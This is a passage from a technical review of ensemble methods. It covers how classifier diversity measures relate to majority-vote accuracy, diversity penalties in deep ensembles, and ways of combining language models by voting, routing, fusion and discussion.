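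| Measure | A and B | D and E |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | 15% | 4% |
| Double fault | 5% | 28% |
| Q | 0.78 | 0.996 |
| ρ | 0.33 | 0.90 |

For a larger ensemble, one computes the measure for every pair of members and takes the average.

### How disagreement and double fault depend on accuracy

A simple identity connects these measures to accuracy. On an input where exactly one of two classifiers is wrong, the pair makes one error, and where both are wrong it makes two. The sum of their error rates is therefore the disagreement plus twice the double fault, and halving it gives

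average error = double fault + ½ × disagreement.

For A and B, this is 5% + 7.5% = 12.5%, the mean of 10% and 15%. The identity also holds when averaged over all pairs in an ensemble, because every member belongs to the same number of pairs.

If two classifiers' average error stays fixed, each extra percentage point of disagreement lowers their double fault, the share of inputs both get wrong, by half a point. This is why people expect diversity to help. But average error usually changes when one ensemble replaces another, and disagreement can rise because the classifiers are worse. Two classifiers that err independently on 10% of inputs disagree on 18% and are both wrong on 1%. If each errs on 30%, they disagree on 42% and are both wrong on 9%.

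The same problem occurs with the five invented classifiers. As before, we assume that A, B and C are all correct on the four inputs where only one of D and E fails.

| | All five | A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | 20% | 13.3% |
| Disagreement | 21.4% | 16.7% |
| Double fault | 9.3% | 5% |
| Error of the vote | 15% | 5% |

Someone who preferred the ensemble with more disagreement would keep D and E, and the vote would make three times as many errors.

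Double fault predicts the right direction here, and it also limits how bad a vote can be. Let W be the share of members that are wrong on an input. A vote can fail only if W is at least ½, in which case 4W² is at least 1. The vote's error is therefore at most four times the average of W² over inputs. That average is the double fault of two members drawn at random with replacement. *Second Order PAC-Bayesian Bounds for the Weighted Majority Vote* (2020) extends this argument to weighted votes and to double faults estimated from a limited sample. For two categories, Theisen and colleagues state the limit as four times the average error minus twice the disagreement, which the identity shows is equivalent. The limit is loose, though. For the five classifiers it is 46%, three times the vote's actual error.

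### Ten measures and four experiments

Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003), in *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*, compared ten measures. Four are the pairwise measures above, and the other six depend on how many members get each input right. Some of the ten are closely related. For example, the Kohavi-Wolpert variance is always (L − 1)/(2L) times the disagreement for an ensemble of L members. Difficulty, another of the six, is the variance across inputs of the share of members that are right, so it is low if every input is about equally hard for the ensemble.

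Kuncheva and Whitaker give an extreme example of how diversity measures can fail to distinguish an accurate ensemble from an inaccurate one. If two of three classifiers are always right and the third is always wrong, the majority vote is always right. If two are always wrong and one is always right, the vote is always wrong. Disagreement is the same in both ensembles, and a measure based on how evenly the members split gives both the highest possible score.

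They ran four experiments to test how closely the measures track the benefit of voting. The first three rows below give correlations with voting's gain over the ensemble's best member. The last row gives average correlations with the ensemble's accuracy. All are rank correlations, which compare orderings rather than sizes, and the table shows their absolute values.

| Ensembles | Correlation |
|---|---|
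| Simulated classifiers, equally accurate and with the same Q for every pair | 0.94 to 0.99 |
| All 563 ways for three classifiers each to get 18 of 30 inputs right | 0.51 to 0.74 |
| 14,700 groups of three classifiers for breast-cancer diagnosis | 0.17 to 0.38 |
| Groups of nine bagged or random classifiers on two data sets | 0.08 to 0.30 |

The measures worked well only in the first experiment, where all the classifiers in an ensemble were equally accurate and all pairs were equally dependent. In the second, the classifiers were still equally accurate, but some pairs were more dependent than others. In one of these ensembles, the vote was right on only 17 of the 30 inputs, one fewer than each classifier alone, even though the average error correlation was slightly negative (−0.06), which most people would take as a sign of useful diversity.

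The breast-cancer experiment used real classifiers, each trained on a different subset of ten measurements of a tissue sample. Kuncheva and Whitaker judged the correlations between the diversity measures and the gain over the best member too low to be useful for prediction. Two correlations had the wrong sign, because groups with more double faults or a higher difficulty score tended to gain slightly more over their best member. They note that voting changed accuracy only a little, so there was little change for any measure to predict.

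In the fourth experiment, double fault sometimes correlated strongly with the vote's accuracy, with a correlation of −0.95 for bagged neural networks classifying speech sounds. Shipp and Kuncheva had similarly found that, of ten measures, only double fault and difficulty correlated reasonably well with majority voting. They weren't surprised, since both measures are indirectly connected to accuracy. A measure that rises whenever members make more errors can predict the vote's error without adding much to what the members' error rates would predict.

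Kuncheva and Whitaker still thought it right to aim for diverse classifiers, but concluded that nobody had found a diversity measure that was useful for building ensembles. They recommended the Q statistic, mainly because it is easy to calculate and interpret.

### Why choosing members for diversity fails

Tang, Suganthan and Yao (2006), in *An analysis of diversity measures*, explained part of this with algebra. They showed that six of the ten measures, including disagreement and double fault, depend on only two things: the members' average accuracy and the sum, over all inputs, of the squared number of members that are wrong. For L members with average error e, N inputs, and lᵢ members wrong on input i,

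disagreement = 2Le/(L − 1) − 2 × (sum of the lᵢ²)/[N × L × (L − 1)].

At a fixed average error, the sum of squares is smallest when the same number of members fail on every input. All six measures then indicate the greatest possible diversity. If the members are 70% accurate, exactly 30% of them are wrong on each input and the vote is always right. Real ensembles rarely achieve this, because some inputs are harder than others and the required number of wrong members may not be a whole number. Five members with 70% accuracy, for example, would need one and a half of them to be wrong on each input.

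Below that maximum, a more diverse ensemble can have a less accurate vote. Suppose two ensembles, each with five classifiers, are tested on the same three inputs. In the first, 5, 1 and 0 members are wrong on the three inputs, and in the second, 3, 3 and 0 are. The average error is 40% in both. The second is more diverse on all six measures, with a disagreement of 40% against 13%, but its vote gets only one input right, while the first ensemble's gets two.

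Tang and colleagues judged an ensemble by its smallest margin of correct over wrong votes on any training example, and found that this margin doesn't always rise with diversity. A search for the most diverse ensemble could also overfit, because diversity measures include no penalty for fitting the training data too closely.

They tested selection by diversity on 11 data sets. For each of 100 random splits of the data, they trained 300 support vector machines, which are classifiers that separate two categories by as wide a gap as possible. Starting with the classifier that had the lowest training error, they repeatedly added whichever one most increased the chosen measure of diversity, until they had 150. The table gives test errors for five of the data sets.

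| Data set | Single model | Chosen for high disagreement | Chosen for low double fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 16.4% | 26.2% | 16.5% |
| Waveform | 9.9% | 18.5% | 11.8% |
| Diabetes | 23.5% | 28.7% | 24.7% |
| Thyroid | 4.9% | 7.4% | 4.9% |
| Breast cancer | 26.8% | 25.8% | 25.4% |

Selecting for diversity beat the single model on only two of the 11 data sets, breast cancer and thyroid, and on thyroid only with one of the measures not shown here. Double fault did better than disagreement on ten of the 11, as we would expect from the identity, because selecting for high disagreement can favor inaccurate classifiers, unlike selecting for low double fault.

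This was a harsh test because accuracy played no direct part after the first choice. It doesn't show that diversity is useless for selection. In Margineantu and Dietterich's experiments with boosted trees, choosing pairs of trees that rarely agreed was one of the two best pruning methods. Tang and colleagues consider the existing measures good enough for generating varied classifiers, but not for deciding which to keep.

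### Good and bad diversity

Disagreement within an ensemble can be a good or bad sign, depending on whether the majority is right. *"Good" and "Bad" Diversity in Majority Vote Ensembles* (Brown and Kuncheva, 2010) expresses this as an exact formula for two categories and an odd number of members.

Let δ be the share of members that disagree with the ensemble's answer on an input. If the vote is right, the dissenters are the members that are wrong, so the average member error is δ and the vote's error is 0. If the vote is wrong, the dissenters are the members that are right, so the average member error is 1 − δ and the vote's error is 1. One therefore subtracts δ from the average error in the first case and adds it in the second. Over a whole data set,

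error of the vote = average member error − good diversity + bad diversity.

Good diversity is the total of δ over inputs where the vote is right, divided by the number of all inputs. Bad diversity is calculated the same way, except that the total is over inputs where the vote is wrong. For the five invented classifiers, the formula gives 20% − 9% + 4% = 15%. Without D and E, it gives 13.3% − 8.3% + 0% = 5%. Dropping those two classifiers lowers good diversity by less than a percentage point and removes all the bad diversity.

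Brown and Kuncheva connect good and bad diversity to the wasted votes behind the patterns of success and failure. Fewer votes are wasted when there is more good diversity or less bad diversity. In the pattern of success, three classifiers that each have an accuracy of 0.6 have good diversity of 0.3 and no bad diversity, so the ensemble's error is 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1. In the pattern of failure, they have no good diversity and bad diversity of 0.2, so the error is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6.

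The formula also gives an exact condition for beating the best member. A vote does so only if

good diversity − bad diversity > average member error − best member's error.

For all five classifiers, the left side is 9 − 4 = 5 percentage points and the gap on the right side is 10, so the ensemble does worse than A. For A, B and C alone, the left side is 8.3 points and the right side is 3.3, so that ensemble does better than A.

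Brown and Kuncheva tried the decomposition on artificial data, using straight lines to separate the two colours of points on a tilted chessboard. One pool contained 2,000 random lines that were slightly better than guessing, and the other contained the best 2,000 of 8,000 such lines. Ensembles from the random pool improved more on their average member, but ensembles from the selected pool had lower error. Both kinds of diversity varied widely from one draw to the next in ensembles of three, but hardly at all in ensembles of 1,001.

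They admit it is hard to recommend a direct way to build ensembles with the formula. Separating good disagreement from bad requires the correct answers, and anyone who has those can calculate the vote's error without the formula.

### Using accuracy as well

A diversity measure that fails alone may still work when combined with accuracy. Lim and Durrant (2020), in *A Diversity-aware Model for Majority Vote Ensemble Accuracy*, predicted a majority vote's accuracy from the members' average accuracy and their average ρ.

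Their model treats votes as draws from an urn of balls marked "right" or "wrong". After each draw, the ball goes back with some extra balls of the same kind, so each vote makes the next one more likely to match it. Average accuracy sets the starting mixture, and ρ sets how many extra balls to add. With three members of accuracy 0.7, the model gives the majority vote an accuracy of 0.784 if ρ is 0, as Condorcet's formula does, but only about 0.732 if ρ is 0.3.

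Lim and Durrant tested the model on simulated data and six real data sets, with ensembles of up to 250 decision trees or linear classifiers. They reported that it predicts accuracy "ridiculously well". Q worked less well in the same model because it overestimated how much the members agreed.

This doesn't contradict the weak correlations in the breast-cancer experiment, which used each measure without accuracy to predict the gain. But the model assumes that all members are equally accurate. Lim and Durrant justify this by arguing that people would normally prune a much weaker member and use a much stronger one by itself. The assumption excludes ensembles whose members differ greatly in accuracy, which are the most likely to do worse than their best member.

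*Quantifying Diversity of Thought* (Ali, 2026) accounts for unequal accuracy in pairs of language models. Two models with different accuracies can't have an error correlation of 1, and their highest possible correlation depends on both accuracies. For the invented classifiers A and B, this ceiling is about 0.79. Dividing their actual correlation of 0.33 by the ceiling gives an adjusted correlation of 0.41, and subtracting that from 1 gives 0.59. This is the number of inputs that A gets wrong and B gets right, 5, divided by the 8.5 expected if they erred independently.

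Only A is right on 10 inputs and only B is right on 5, and the difference equals A's lead in accuracy. The same holds for every pair of models, so the larger the gap in accuracy, the more errors the weaker model can introduce relative to the number it can correct.

Ali tested this with ten open-weight language models that answered each question repeatedly. He pooled the answers of two models at a time, giving the weaker one 40% of the weight. The raw correlation explained at most 9% of the variation in gains on any of three test sets. The adjusted correlation explained 67% on one of them, SuperGPQA, a collection of graduate-level questions. A formula that also used the two models' accuracies ranked the pairs fairly well on two further test sets without refitting. Its rank correlation with the actual gains was 0.51 on science questions and 0.84 on computer-forensics tasks.

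### An audit of diversity measures for language models

Donghwan Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, tested five diversity measures against the gain of a three-model vote over its best member, the hardest comparison for such a vote. The three benchmarks were MMLU-Pro, which tests general knowledge and reasoning; TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions; and MuSiQue, which requires models to combine facts from several paragraphs. On each benchmark, Kim formed every possible group of three models and counted a question as right if at least two of them answered it correctly.

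| | MMLU-Pro | TruthfulQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 30 | 22 | 20 |
| Questions | 453 | 400 | 578 |
| Groups of three | 4,060 | 1,540 | 1,140 |
| Groups that beat their best member | 9.95% | 4.68% | 0.61% |
| The same, with the best member chosen on other questions | 16.2% | 12.8% | 3.4% |
| Average gain, in percentage points | −3.7 | −2.7 | −7.1 |

In the fourth row, Kim picked the best member on the same questions used for scoring. For the fifth, Kim picked it on a random half of the questions and scored on the other half, repeating this 20 times. The vote succeeded more often in the fifth row, though most groups still lost. The increase came only from cases where the chosen model was not the best one on the new questions.

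In every group of three models, at least one member correctly answered a question that the best member got wrong, so an oracle that picked the correct answer whenever any member gave it would always have beaten the best member. But on average, the other two members overruled the best one wrongly 2.7 to 3.9 times as often as they overruled it correctly, depending on the benchmark.

Four of the five measures come from the two-by-two table. They include disagreement, double fault and their sum, which Kim calls strict diversity: the share of questions on which at least one of a pair is wrong. From the identity for average error,

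strict diversity = 2 × average error − double fault.

Strict diversity therefore depends heavily on how inaccurate the members are. Its rank correlation with their average error was 0.991 on MMLU-Pro, 0.988 on TruthfulQA and 0.967 on MuSiQue. Ranking groups from most to least strictly diverse is almost the same as ranking them from least to most accurate.

The fourth measure, error overlap, is the share of a pair's failures that the two members have in common. The fifth, focal diversity, is higher when other members tend to succeed where a given member fails. Kim calculated each measure's rank correlation with the gain, then recalculated it after controlling for the best and average accuracy in each group.

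| Measure | MMLU-Pro, raw | MMLU-Pro, adjusted | TruthfulQA, raw | TruthfulQA, adjusted | MuSiQue, raw | MuSiQue, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict diversity | −0.675 | 0.324 | −0.571 | 0.239 | −0.425 | 0.006 |
| Disagreement | −0.690 | 0.290 | −0.621 | 0.246 | −0.585 | −0.130 |
| Double fault | −0.482 | −0.398 | −0.299 | −0.515 | −0.182 | −0.175 |
| Error overlap | 0.517 | −0.209 | 0.544 | −0.179 | 0.518 | 0.163 |
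| Focal diversity | −0.486 | 0.106 | −0.499 | 0.085 | −0.598 | −0.335 |

In the raw figures, disagreement is associated with worse results and overlapping errors with better ones. On the two multiple-choice benchmarks, this pattern mostly reflects accuracy, since the adjustment reverses both signs. Double fault keeps its sign, but its correlation shrinks to −0.284, −0.204 and −0.065 when Kim controls for the accuracy of all three members instead of only the best and average accuracy.

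Some of what remains for double fault is arithmetic. On questions where exactly two of three members fail, one of the three pairs has a double fault. Where all three fail, all three pairs do. If D is the average double fault and F the co-failure rate, the share of questions on which every member is wrong, then 3D equals the share with exactly two failures plus 3F. The vote is wrong whenever two or three members fail, so its error is 3D − 2F. Subtracting the best member's accuracy, B, from the vote's accuracy gives the gain:

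G = 1 − B − 3D + 2F.

This identity explains a puzzling result from the section on majority voting. Three arrangements of classifiers had the same accuracies and the same double fault, 0.2, but their majority votes were right 80%, 60% and 40% of the time. Their co-failure rates were 0.2, 0.1 and 0, so 3D − 2F gives errors of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. At a given double fault, a vote does better if its shared failures involve all three members, because two wrong answers are enough to make the majority wrong and a third adds no further error.

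Because D appears in the formula for the gain, a negative correlation between D and the gain is partly built in. Kim therefore uses double fault to diagnose shared failures, not as independent evidence that a group will do well.

A diversity measure could still be useful if it improved predictions on new questions. Kim used accuracies and diversity from half the questions to predict each group's gain on the other half. A group's best and average accuracy explained between 39% and 59% of the variation in gain, depending on the benchmark, and adding a diversity measure raised this by at most six percentage points. The accuracies of all three members explained between 51% and 65%, and adding a diversity measure to these raised the figure by at most 0.1 percentage points.

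The exact percentages depend on which questions and models the audit includes. Kim kept only questions for which every model gave a readable answer, and these were easier than the rest. When Kim instead used all the questions that a given group had answered, the success rate on MMLU-Pro fell from 9.95% to 7.78%. The 4,060 groups were also built from only 30 models and overlap heavily, so they provide much less evidence than independent groups would. The benchmarks used different sets of models, but the success rates barely changed when Kim repeated the analysis with the 19 models common to all three.

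The TruthfulQA results replace an earlier set that Kim withdrew. In that set, the correct answer was always option A, so a model that favoured the first option would have scored well without knowing the answers. Kim shuffled the options and collected new answers in November 2026. On MuSiQue, models write free-form answers, and counting how many are right requires the answer key. A vote for the most common answer can be used without the key, but it beat the best member in only three of the 1,140 groups. The adjusted correlation for double fault is also uncertain on MuSiQue, and it was positive in a smaller set of 12 models.

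Kim's percentages count every possible group, including many that combine a strong model with two weak ones (the models' scores on MMLU-Pro ranged from 49% to 85%). Few people would choose such groups, so 9.95% is not the success rate to expect from careful selection. Kim recommends looking for models that complement each other among those of similar accuracy, then comparing their vote on held-out data with a single model chosen in advance. The audit doesn't test how often that procedure would find a winning group.

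## Why encouraging diversity helps small models and can harm large neural networks

Random forests often predict better because their trees are deliberately weakened. This success encouraged people to make the members of other ensembles more diverse too, even if each member became less accurate. Experiments suggest that whether this helps neural networks depends on their size. Ensembles of small networks often improve, as forests do, but ensembles of large image classifiers usually don't.

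### Why weaker trees can make a better forest

A tree in a random forest chooses each split from a few random features, so it often has to use a poor one. Breiman explained why this can pay off with an upper limit on the forest's error. On each input, take the share of trees that vote for the correct category and subtract the largest share for any wrong one. The average of this margin over all inputs is the forest's strength, s. The correlation, ρ̄, measures how strongly the trees tend to be right and wrong on the same inputs. For a forest with many trees,

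error of the forest ≤ ρ̄(1 − s²)/s².

The forest is wrong only where its margin falls below zero, which is more than s below the average. Chebyshev's inequality limits the share of inputs where this can happen to at most the margin's variance divided by s². The variance of a single tree's margin is on average at most 1 − s². Combining many trees averages out the variation they don't share, so the variance of the forest's margin is at most ρ̄(1 − s²).

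With two categories, s is twice the trees' accuracy minus 1. If the trees are right 80% of the time and ρ̄ is 0.3, the limit is 53%. If weakening them to 75% lowers ρ̄ to 0.1, the limit drops to 30%. Breiman expected the limit to be loose and used it mainly as a guide, in which a smaller ratio ρ̄/s² is better.

Breiman tested this on sonar readings by growing 400,000 trees that chose from between 1 and 50 features at each split. Beyond about four features, the trees' strength stopped rising but their correlation kept increasing. The forest's error was lowest at around four to eight features and then slowly rose.

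Weakening the trees further doesn't always help. Breiman also generated data with ten categories and 1,000 features, each carrying only a little information.

| Features to choose from | Error of the average tree | Strength | Correlation | ρ̄/s² | Error of the forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0.069 | 0.012 | 2.5 | 10.7% |
| 10 | 65% | 0.22 | 0.045 | 0.91 | 3.0% |
| 25 | 60% | 0.28 | 0.065 | 0.83 | 2.8% |

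Here the least correlated trees made the worst forest, although its error was still changing when Breiman stopped at 2,500 trees. In regression, too, Breiman needed a fairly large number of features, because adding them made the trees much more accurate and only slightly more correlated.

### Training networks to disagree

The members of a deep ensemble usually differ only through chance, in their initial weights and the order in which they see the examples. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, tested what happens when training pushes such networks apart or pulls them together. They define

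diversity = average member loss − ensemble loss,

where the loss is cross-entropy and the ensemble takes the plain mean of its members' probabilities. With squared error, the same definition would give the ambiguity. All the networks then train together to minimise

training loss = average member loss − β × diversity.

When β is 0, each network in effect trains alone. A positive β encourages diversity and a negative one discourages it. At β = 1, the expression reduces to the ensemble's loss. Abe and colleagues write this weight with the opposite sign. They also tried three other measures of diversity in the penalty. One, from Ortega and colleagues, is based on the variance of the probabilities that the members give to the correct category.

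Abe and colleagues trained 574 ensembles, most with four members, on four collections of photographs. The small networks were ResNet-8 and LeNet. The large ones, such as ResNet-18, were of commonly used sizes.

| | Small networks | Large networks |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraging diversity | Better in 73% of 86 ensembles | Worse in 61% of 134, no significant change in 29% |
| Discouraging diversity | Worse in 56% of 82, unchanged in 40% | Similar or better in 74% of 149 |

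On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, the harm was modest. Three ResNet-18 networks trained in the standard way had a combined accuracy of 71.5%. Encouraging diversity lowered this to 71.1% at β = 0.5 and 70.2% at β = 0.9. Slightly discouraging diversity, with β = −0.1, gave 71.4%.

Bagging can also make large networks worse. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) attributes this largely to each network learning from less data, since the accuracy of deep networks depends heavily on the amount of training data.

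An ensemble still needs some diversity. The BatchEnsemble method saves memory by having members share most of their weights, with small individual adjustments. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) tested it with four small networks that classified handwritten digits. The four networks almost never disagreed, even on images unlike those in training, and the ensemble behaved much like a single model. Networks trained separately disagreed substantially.

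### Why confident, correct predictions suffer

Suppose four networks each give the correct category a probability of 0.99. The ensemble's cross-entropy is 0.010 and its diversity is zero. Because no probability can exceed 1, the networks can differ substantially only if some of them give the correct category a lower probability. If two of them drop to 0.79, the mean falls to 0.89 and the ensemble's cross-entropy rises to 0.117, while its diversity rises to only 0.006. Networks can differ more on an uncertain input without lowering their mean. For example, two networks that both give the correct category a probability of 0.5 could move to 0.3 and 0.7.

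Abe and colleagues argue that encouraging diversity harms large networks because most of their predictions are already confident and correct. Ideally, training would increase diversity only on inputs that the ensemble would otherwise get wrong, but that would require knowing those inputs in advance. To test their explanation, they examined the test images on which diversity training had produced the most disagreement. A standard ensemble would have classified most of them correctly. The same was true of small networks, but these have fewer confident, correct predictions to spoil and more errors that greater diversity might fix.

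Two further results fit this explanation. Numerical predictions have no upper limit, unlike probabilities, so one network can predict too high while another predicts too low. As expected, encouraging diversity could improve ensembles of large regression networks. It also did less harm to classifiers trained with label smoothing, which discourages probabilities close to 1. Abe and colleagues are less sure why discouraging diversity sometimes helps large networks. They suggest it may reduce the variance of the individual networks, as making them larger does, but they didn't test this.

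More diversity doesn't guarantee a gain in regression either. Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, typically learn to predict numerical values. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) spread out the initial weights of the diffusion models in an ensemble, which made them only slightly more diverse and didn't improve performance. This is weak evidence about what a larger increase in diversity would do.

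### Diversity that cancels out

Setting β to 1 trains the networks jointly to minimise the loss that the ensemble will be judged by. *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* (Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues, 2023) compared this with separate training for eight network designs on ImageNet. Separate training gave a more accurate ensemble for all eight, by between 4 and 14 percentage points. With five ResNet-18 networks, for example, accuracy was 68.1% after separate training and 62.7% after joint training.

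They call the cause "learner collusion", although it needs no intention on the networks' part. Suppose two networks both correctly predict a temperature of 20 degrees. If one now predicts 25 and the other 15, their mean is still 20. The diversity has risen from 0 to 25, but so has the average member error, and the ensemble is no better than before. The training loss changes by

25 × (1 − β).

The offsets therefore raise the loss when β is below 1 and have no effect on it when β = 1. When β is above 1, they lower the loss, which falls without limit as the offsets grow. Jeffares and colleagues prove that the same problem arises for a broad class of loss functions when β is above 1.

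They looked for such offsets in regression on four sets of tabular data. As β approached 1, diversity on the test data rose sharply, often to well above the ensemble's own error. Removing each network's constant offset, which doesn't change the mean, typically eliminated about half of this diversity. With β near 1, leaving out some networks at random greatly increased the error because the remaining offsets no longer cancelled, but at lower values it did little harm. A jointly trained ensemble is therefore a poor candidate for pruning.

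Offsets that cancel on the training data may not cancel on new inputs. In tests on images, the gap between training and test loss was larger for jointly trained ensembles than for separately trained ones. Jeffares and colleagues suggest that intermediate values of β might still be useful. For large classifiers, however, Abe and colleagues' ImageNet results show a small loss of accuracy even at β = 0.5.

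### Stronger members or more varied ones

Members can also differ without a penalty that lowers their accuracy, for instance by having different designs. In a second study, Abe and colleagues drew on 304 separately trained networks. They built almost 1,500 mixed ensembles, each with four networks of similar performance, and 25 ensembles whose four members shared one design.

Among ensembles whose members had the same average loss, mixed ones were generally slightly better. But the best ensembles usually consisted of the strongest networks, even though those networks made very similar predictions. Choosing stronger members improved an ensemble far more than choosing more varied ones.

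Among random forests, by contrast, the best forest was also the most diverse. To see where the pattern changes, Abe and colleagues gradually made the networks in an ensemble wider or deeper. The ensembles kept improving, but their diversity first rose and then fell. The later improvement came entirely from better members. This agrees with Theisen and colleagues' earlier finding that voting helps less once networks are large enough to fit their training data perfectly.

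The advice to prefer stronger members helps only when stronger models are available. If all the candidates are about equally accurate, choosing varied ones does no harm and may help a little. The study didn't test adding a weaker but very different network to a strong one, because each mixed ensemble contained only networks of similar performance.

### One large network or several small ones

Even if stronger members matter most, several narrow networks can be more accurate together than one wide network with the same total number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that a network learns. In *Deep Ensembles on a Fixed Memory Budget* (Chirkova, Lobacheva and Vetrov, 2020), a standard WideResNet with 36.8 million parameters classified 80.6% of the images in CIFAR-100 correctly, while sixteen networks a quarter as wide reached 82.5% together.

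The same advantage appeared with another type of image network and with networks that translated German into English, and it disappeared only at the smallest budgets. The proposed explanation is that very narrow networks are too weak, while very wide ones gain little from becoming wider. A large budget is therefore usually best divided among several medium-sized networks.

Lobacheva, Chirkova and colleagues (2020), in *On Power Laws in Deep Ensembles*, derived how the loss falls as an ensemble grows. For one input, let μ be the average probability that networks trained in the same way give the correct category, and σ² the variance of that probability between training runs. With M independently trained members, the expected cross-entropy is approximately

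−ln μ + σ²/(2μ²M).

The first term is the loss of an ensemble with unlimited members, and the second is the part that adding members can still remove. If μ is 0.5 and σ is 0.2, going from one member to an unlimited number lowers the loss by about 0.08. If μ is 0.95 and σ is 0.05, it lowers the loss by only about 0.001. Combining confident, correct networks therefore improves the loss very little.

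Lobacheva and colleagues found that the largest networks gained less from ensembling. They think this may be because large networks need more careful tuning or are less diverse. They could also predict how best to divide a budget by fitting curves to the losses of small ensembles. With six trained networks, they usually predicted the best number of members or the next option above or below it.

Lobacheva and colleagues report that moderately sized ensembles were only somewhat slower to train and run than one wide network with the same total number of parameters.

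*Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan et al., 2022) instead compared ensembles with larger networks that performed equally well. An ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks scored almost the same on CIFAR-10 as one wider network. Both improved on a single ResNet-18, mostly on the same images. The correlation between their improvements was 0.81 on the usual test images and 0.76 on a newly collected set.

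They also tested the belief that ensembles cope better with unfamiliar data. On several sets of altered or newly collected images, ensembles were about as accurate as expected for single networks with the same accuracy on ordinary images. Even ensembles that combined different network designs had no extra advantage. Abe and colleagues conclude that a suitable larger network can provide the same benefits as an ensemble, but acknowledge that training one to do so isn't always straightforward. They matched ensembles and single networks by performance, not by the resources they used, so their results are compatible with the finding that several smaller networks can make better use of a fixed number of parameters.

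Other researchers disagree about unfamiliar data. According to *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), Zhang and Bottou found in 2023 that ensembles of small networks did substantially better than a larger network on such data, but about as well on ordinary data. The review says a 2025 study confirmed this when the number of training steps was matched. But it also cites 2026 work in which training each member better helped more than enlarging the ensemble, which agrees with the results on stronger members.

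Ensembles may be particularly useful when data are scarcer than computing power. In *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026) trained language models on only 100 million tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Earlier recipes for such limited data could produce worse models when given more computation. Baron and colleagues used some of the computation to train additional ensemble members, and their results improved steadily as computation increased. Their recipe achieved 14% lower perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token, than earlier recipes. They also improved the training settings, which may explain part of this gain.

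### Members trained on different data

The strongest evidence in favour of diversity comes from models that learned in very different ways. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk, 2021) compared 82 image classifiers. It paired a standard ResNet-50 with models that were increasingly different from it: a new random start, different training settings, a different design, a different training method and different training data. All the models in this main comparison scored 74–78% on ImageNet, so differences in accuracy could not explain much of the results.

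The more the two models' training differed, the more often exactly one of them was right. The pair also got a larger share of these cases right, because each model tended to be more confident where it was right. For example, a version of CLIP, a model trained on images and text from the web, did better on man-made objects, while ResNet-50 did better on nature. The best pair combined ResNet-50 (76.5% accuracy) with a version of ALIGN, another web-trained model (75.5%). Together they reached 83.4%, almost seven points above ResNet-50 alone.

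A weaker model could even improve a much stronger one.

| Stronger model | Weaker model | Accuracy together | Gain over the stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B3, 80.9% | ALIGN-ZS, 75.5% | 84.9% | 4.0 points |
| ALIGN, 84.7% | Inception-V3, 77.9% | 85.8% | 1.1 points |
| CLIP-L, 85.1% | SEResNeXt-26d, 77.6% | 85.7% | 0.6 points |
| BiT-1k, 82.9% | ALIGN-ZS, 75.5% | 83.2% | 0.3 points |

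Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues searched for the best partner for each strong model, so an arbitrary partner would probably add less. The two models in every row differ in training method, and those in the first three rows also differ in training data.

These results are consistent with the experiments on diversity penalties. A penalty makes networks differ by making them less accurate, whereas these models differed because they had learned from different data or in different ways. The results are also consistent with the advice to look for stronger models first, since the best pair's 83.4% is still below the 85.1% that CLIP-L reaches alone.

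However, different designs and earlier training don't guarantee different errors. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models* (2026) compared six models that classified brain tumours in MRI scans. Any two gave the same answer on at least 95.4% of the test images, and all six were wrong on 52 of about 1,600, so an oracle that picked the best model for each image would have reached 96.75%. The plain average and the majority vote both scored 95.44%, and stacking scored 95.75%. None of the ensembles was significantly more accurate than the best single model, but the plain average had the best-calibrated probabilities, meaning they most closely matched how often the predictions were right.

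Recent work on vision-language models, which answer questions about images, also finds that related models tend to fail on the same questions. *Hidden Clones* (2026) identifies model family as the main source of correlated errors. *Diversity Matters* (2026) combined models of different sizes from the Qwen family. Their vote was often less accurate than the largest model alone, because the smaller models could outvote it. A method that accounted for the models' confidence did better than the largest model, so the smaller ones did contribute useful information.

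## Combining different language models

Language models from different companies have different training data, sizes and designs, so one might expect them to make better partners than several copies of one model. But they also differ widely in accuracy, and they often fail on the same questions. Developers combine them in four main ways:

- In voting, every model answers the question and the most common answer wins.
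- In routing, a program reads the question and sends it to one model. A cascade is a version in which a cheap model answers first and a stronger one takes over if the first answer looks unreliable.
- In fusion, a further model reads all the answers and writes a new one. Mixture-of-agents, a design from 2024, does this in layers, with the models in each layer reading the previous layer's answers.
- In discussion, the models read and criticise each other's answers and revise their own before the system settles on a final answer.

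Some systems instead combine models token by token, averaging the models' probabilities for the next token and sampling a token from the result. Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Ensembling from the Perspective of Mixture Models*, prove that this is equivalent to picking one model at random for each token and sampling from that model alone. Either way, a token's probability is the average of the probabilities the models give it. Running one model per token made their version 1.78 to 2.68 times as fast as the usual one.

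The equivalence also implies that if the whole answer is a single token, such as the letter of an option, the expected accuracy is the average accuracy of the members, so it can't exceed the best member's. Similarly, Komiyama and colleagues prove that a system that picks a model at random and asks it once does best when all the weight is on the best model. With longer answers, several models write parts of one text, which could turn out better or worse than what any of them would write alone.

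### A ceiling for voting and routing

The final answer of a vote or a router always comes from one of the members. On a question that every member gets wrong, the final answer is therefore wrong too, which means that

accuracy ≤ 1 − co-failure rate.

An oracle reaches this ceiling, because it is right whenever at least one member is. Subtracting the best member's accuracy gives the most that any vote or router can gain over that member:

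largest possible gain = best member's error − co-failure rate.

Choosing among the members' answers can improve on the best member's accuracy by at most the share of questions that the best member gets wrong and at least one other member gets right. Fusion and discussion can exceed this limit because they may produce an answer that no member gave at first, but they may also turn a right answer into a wrong one.

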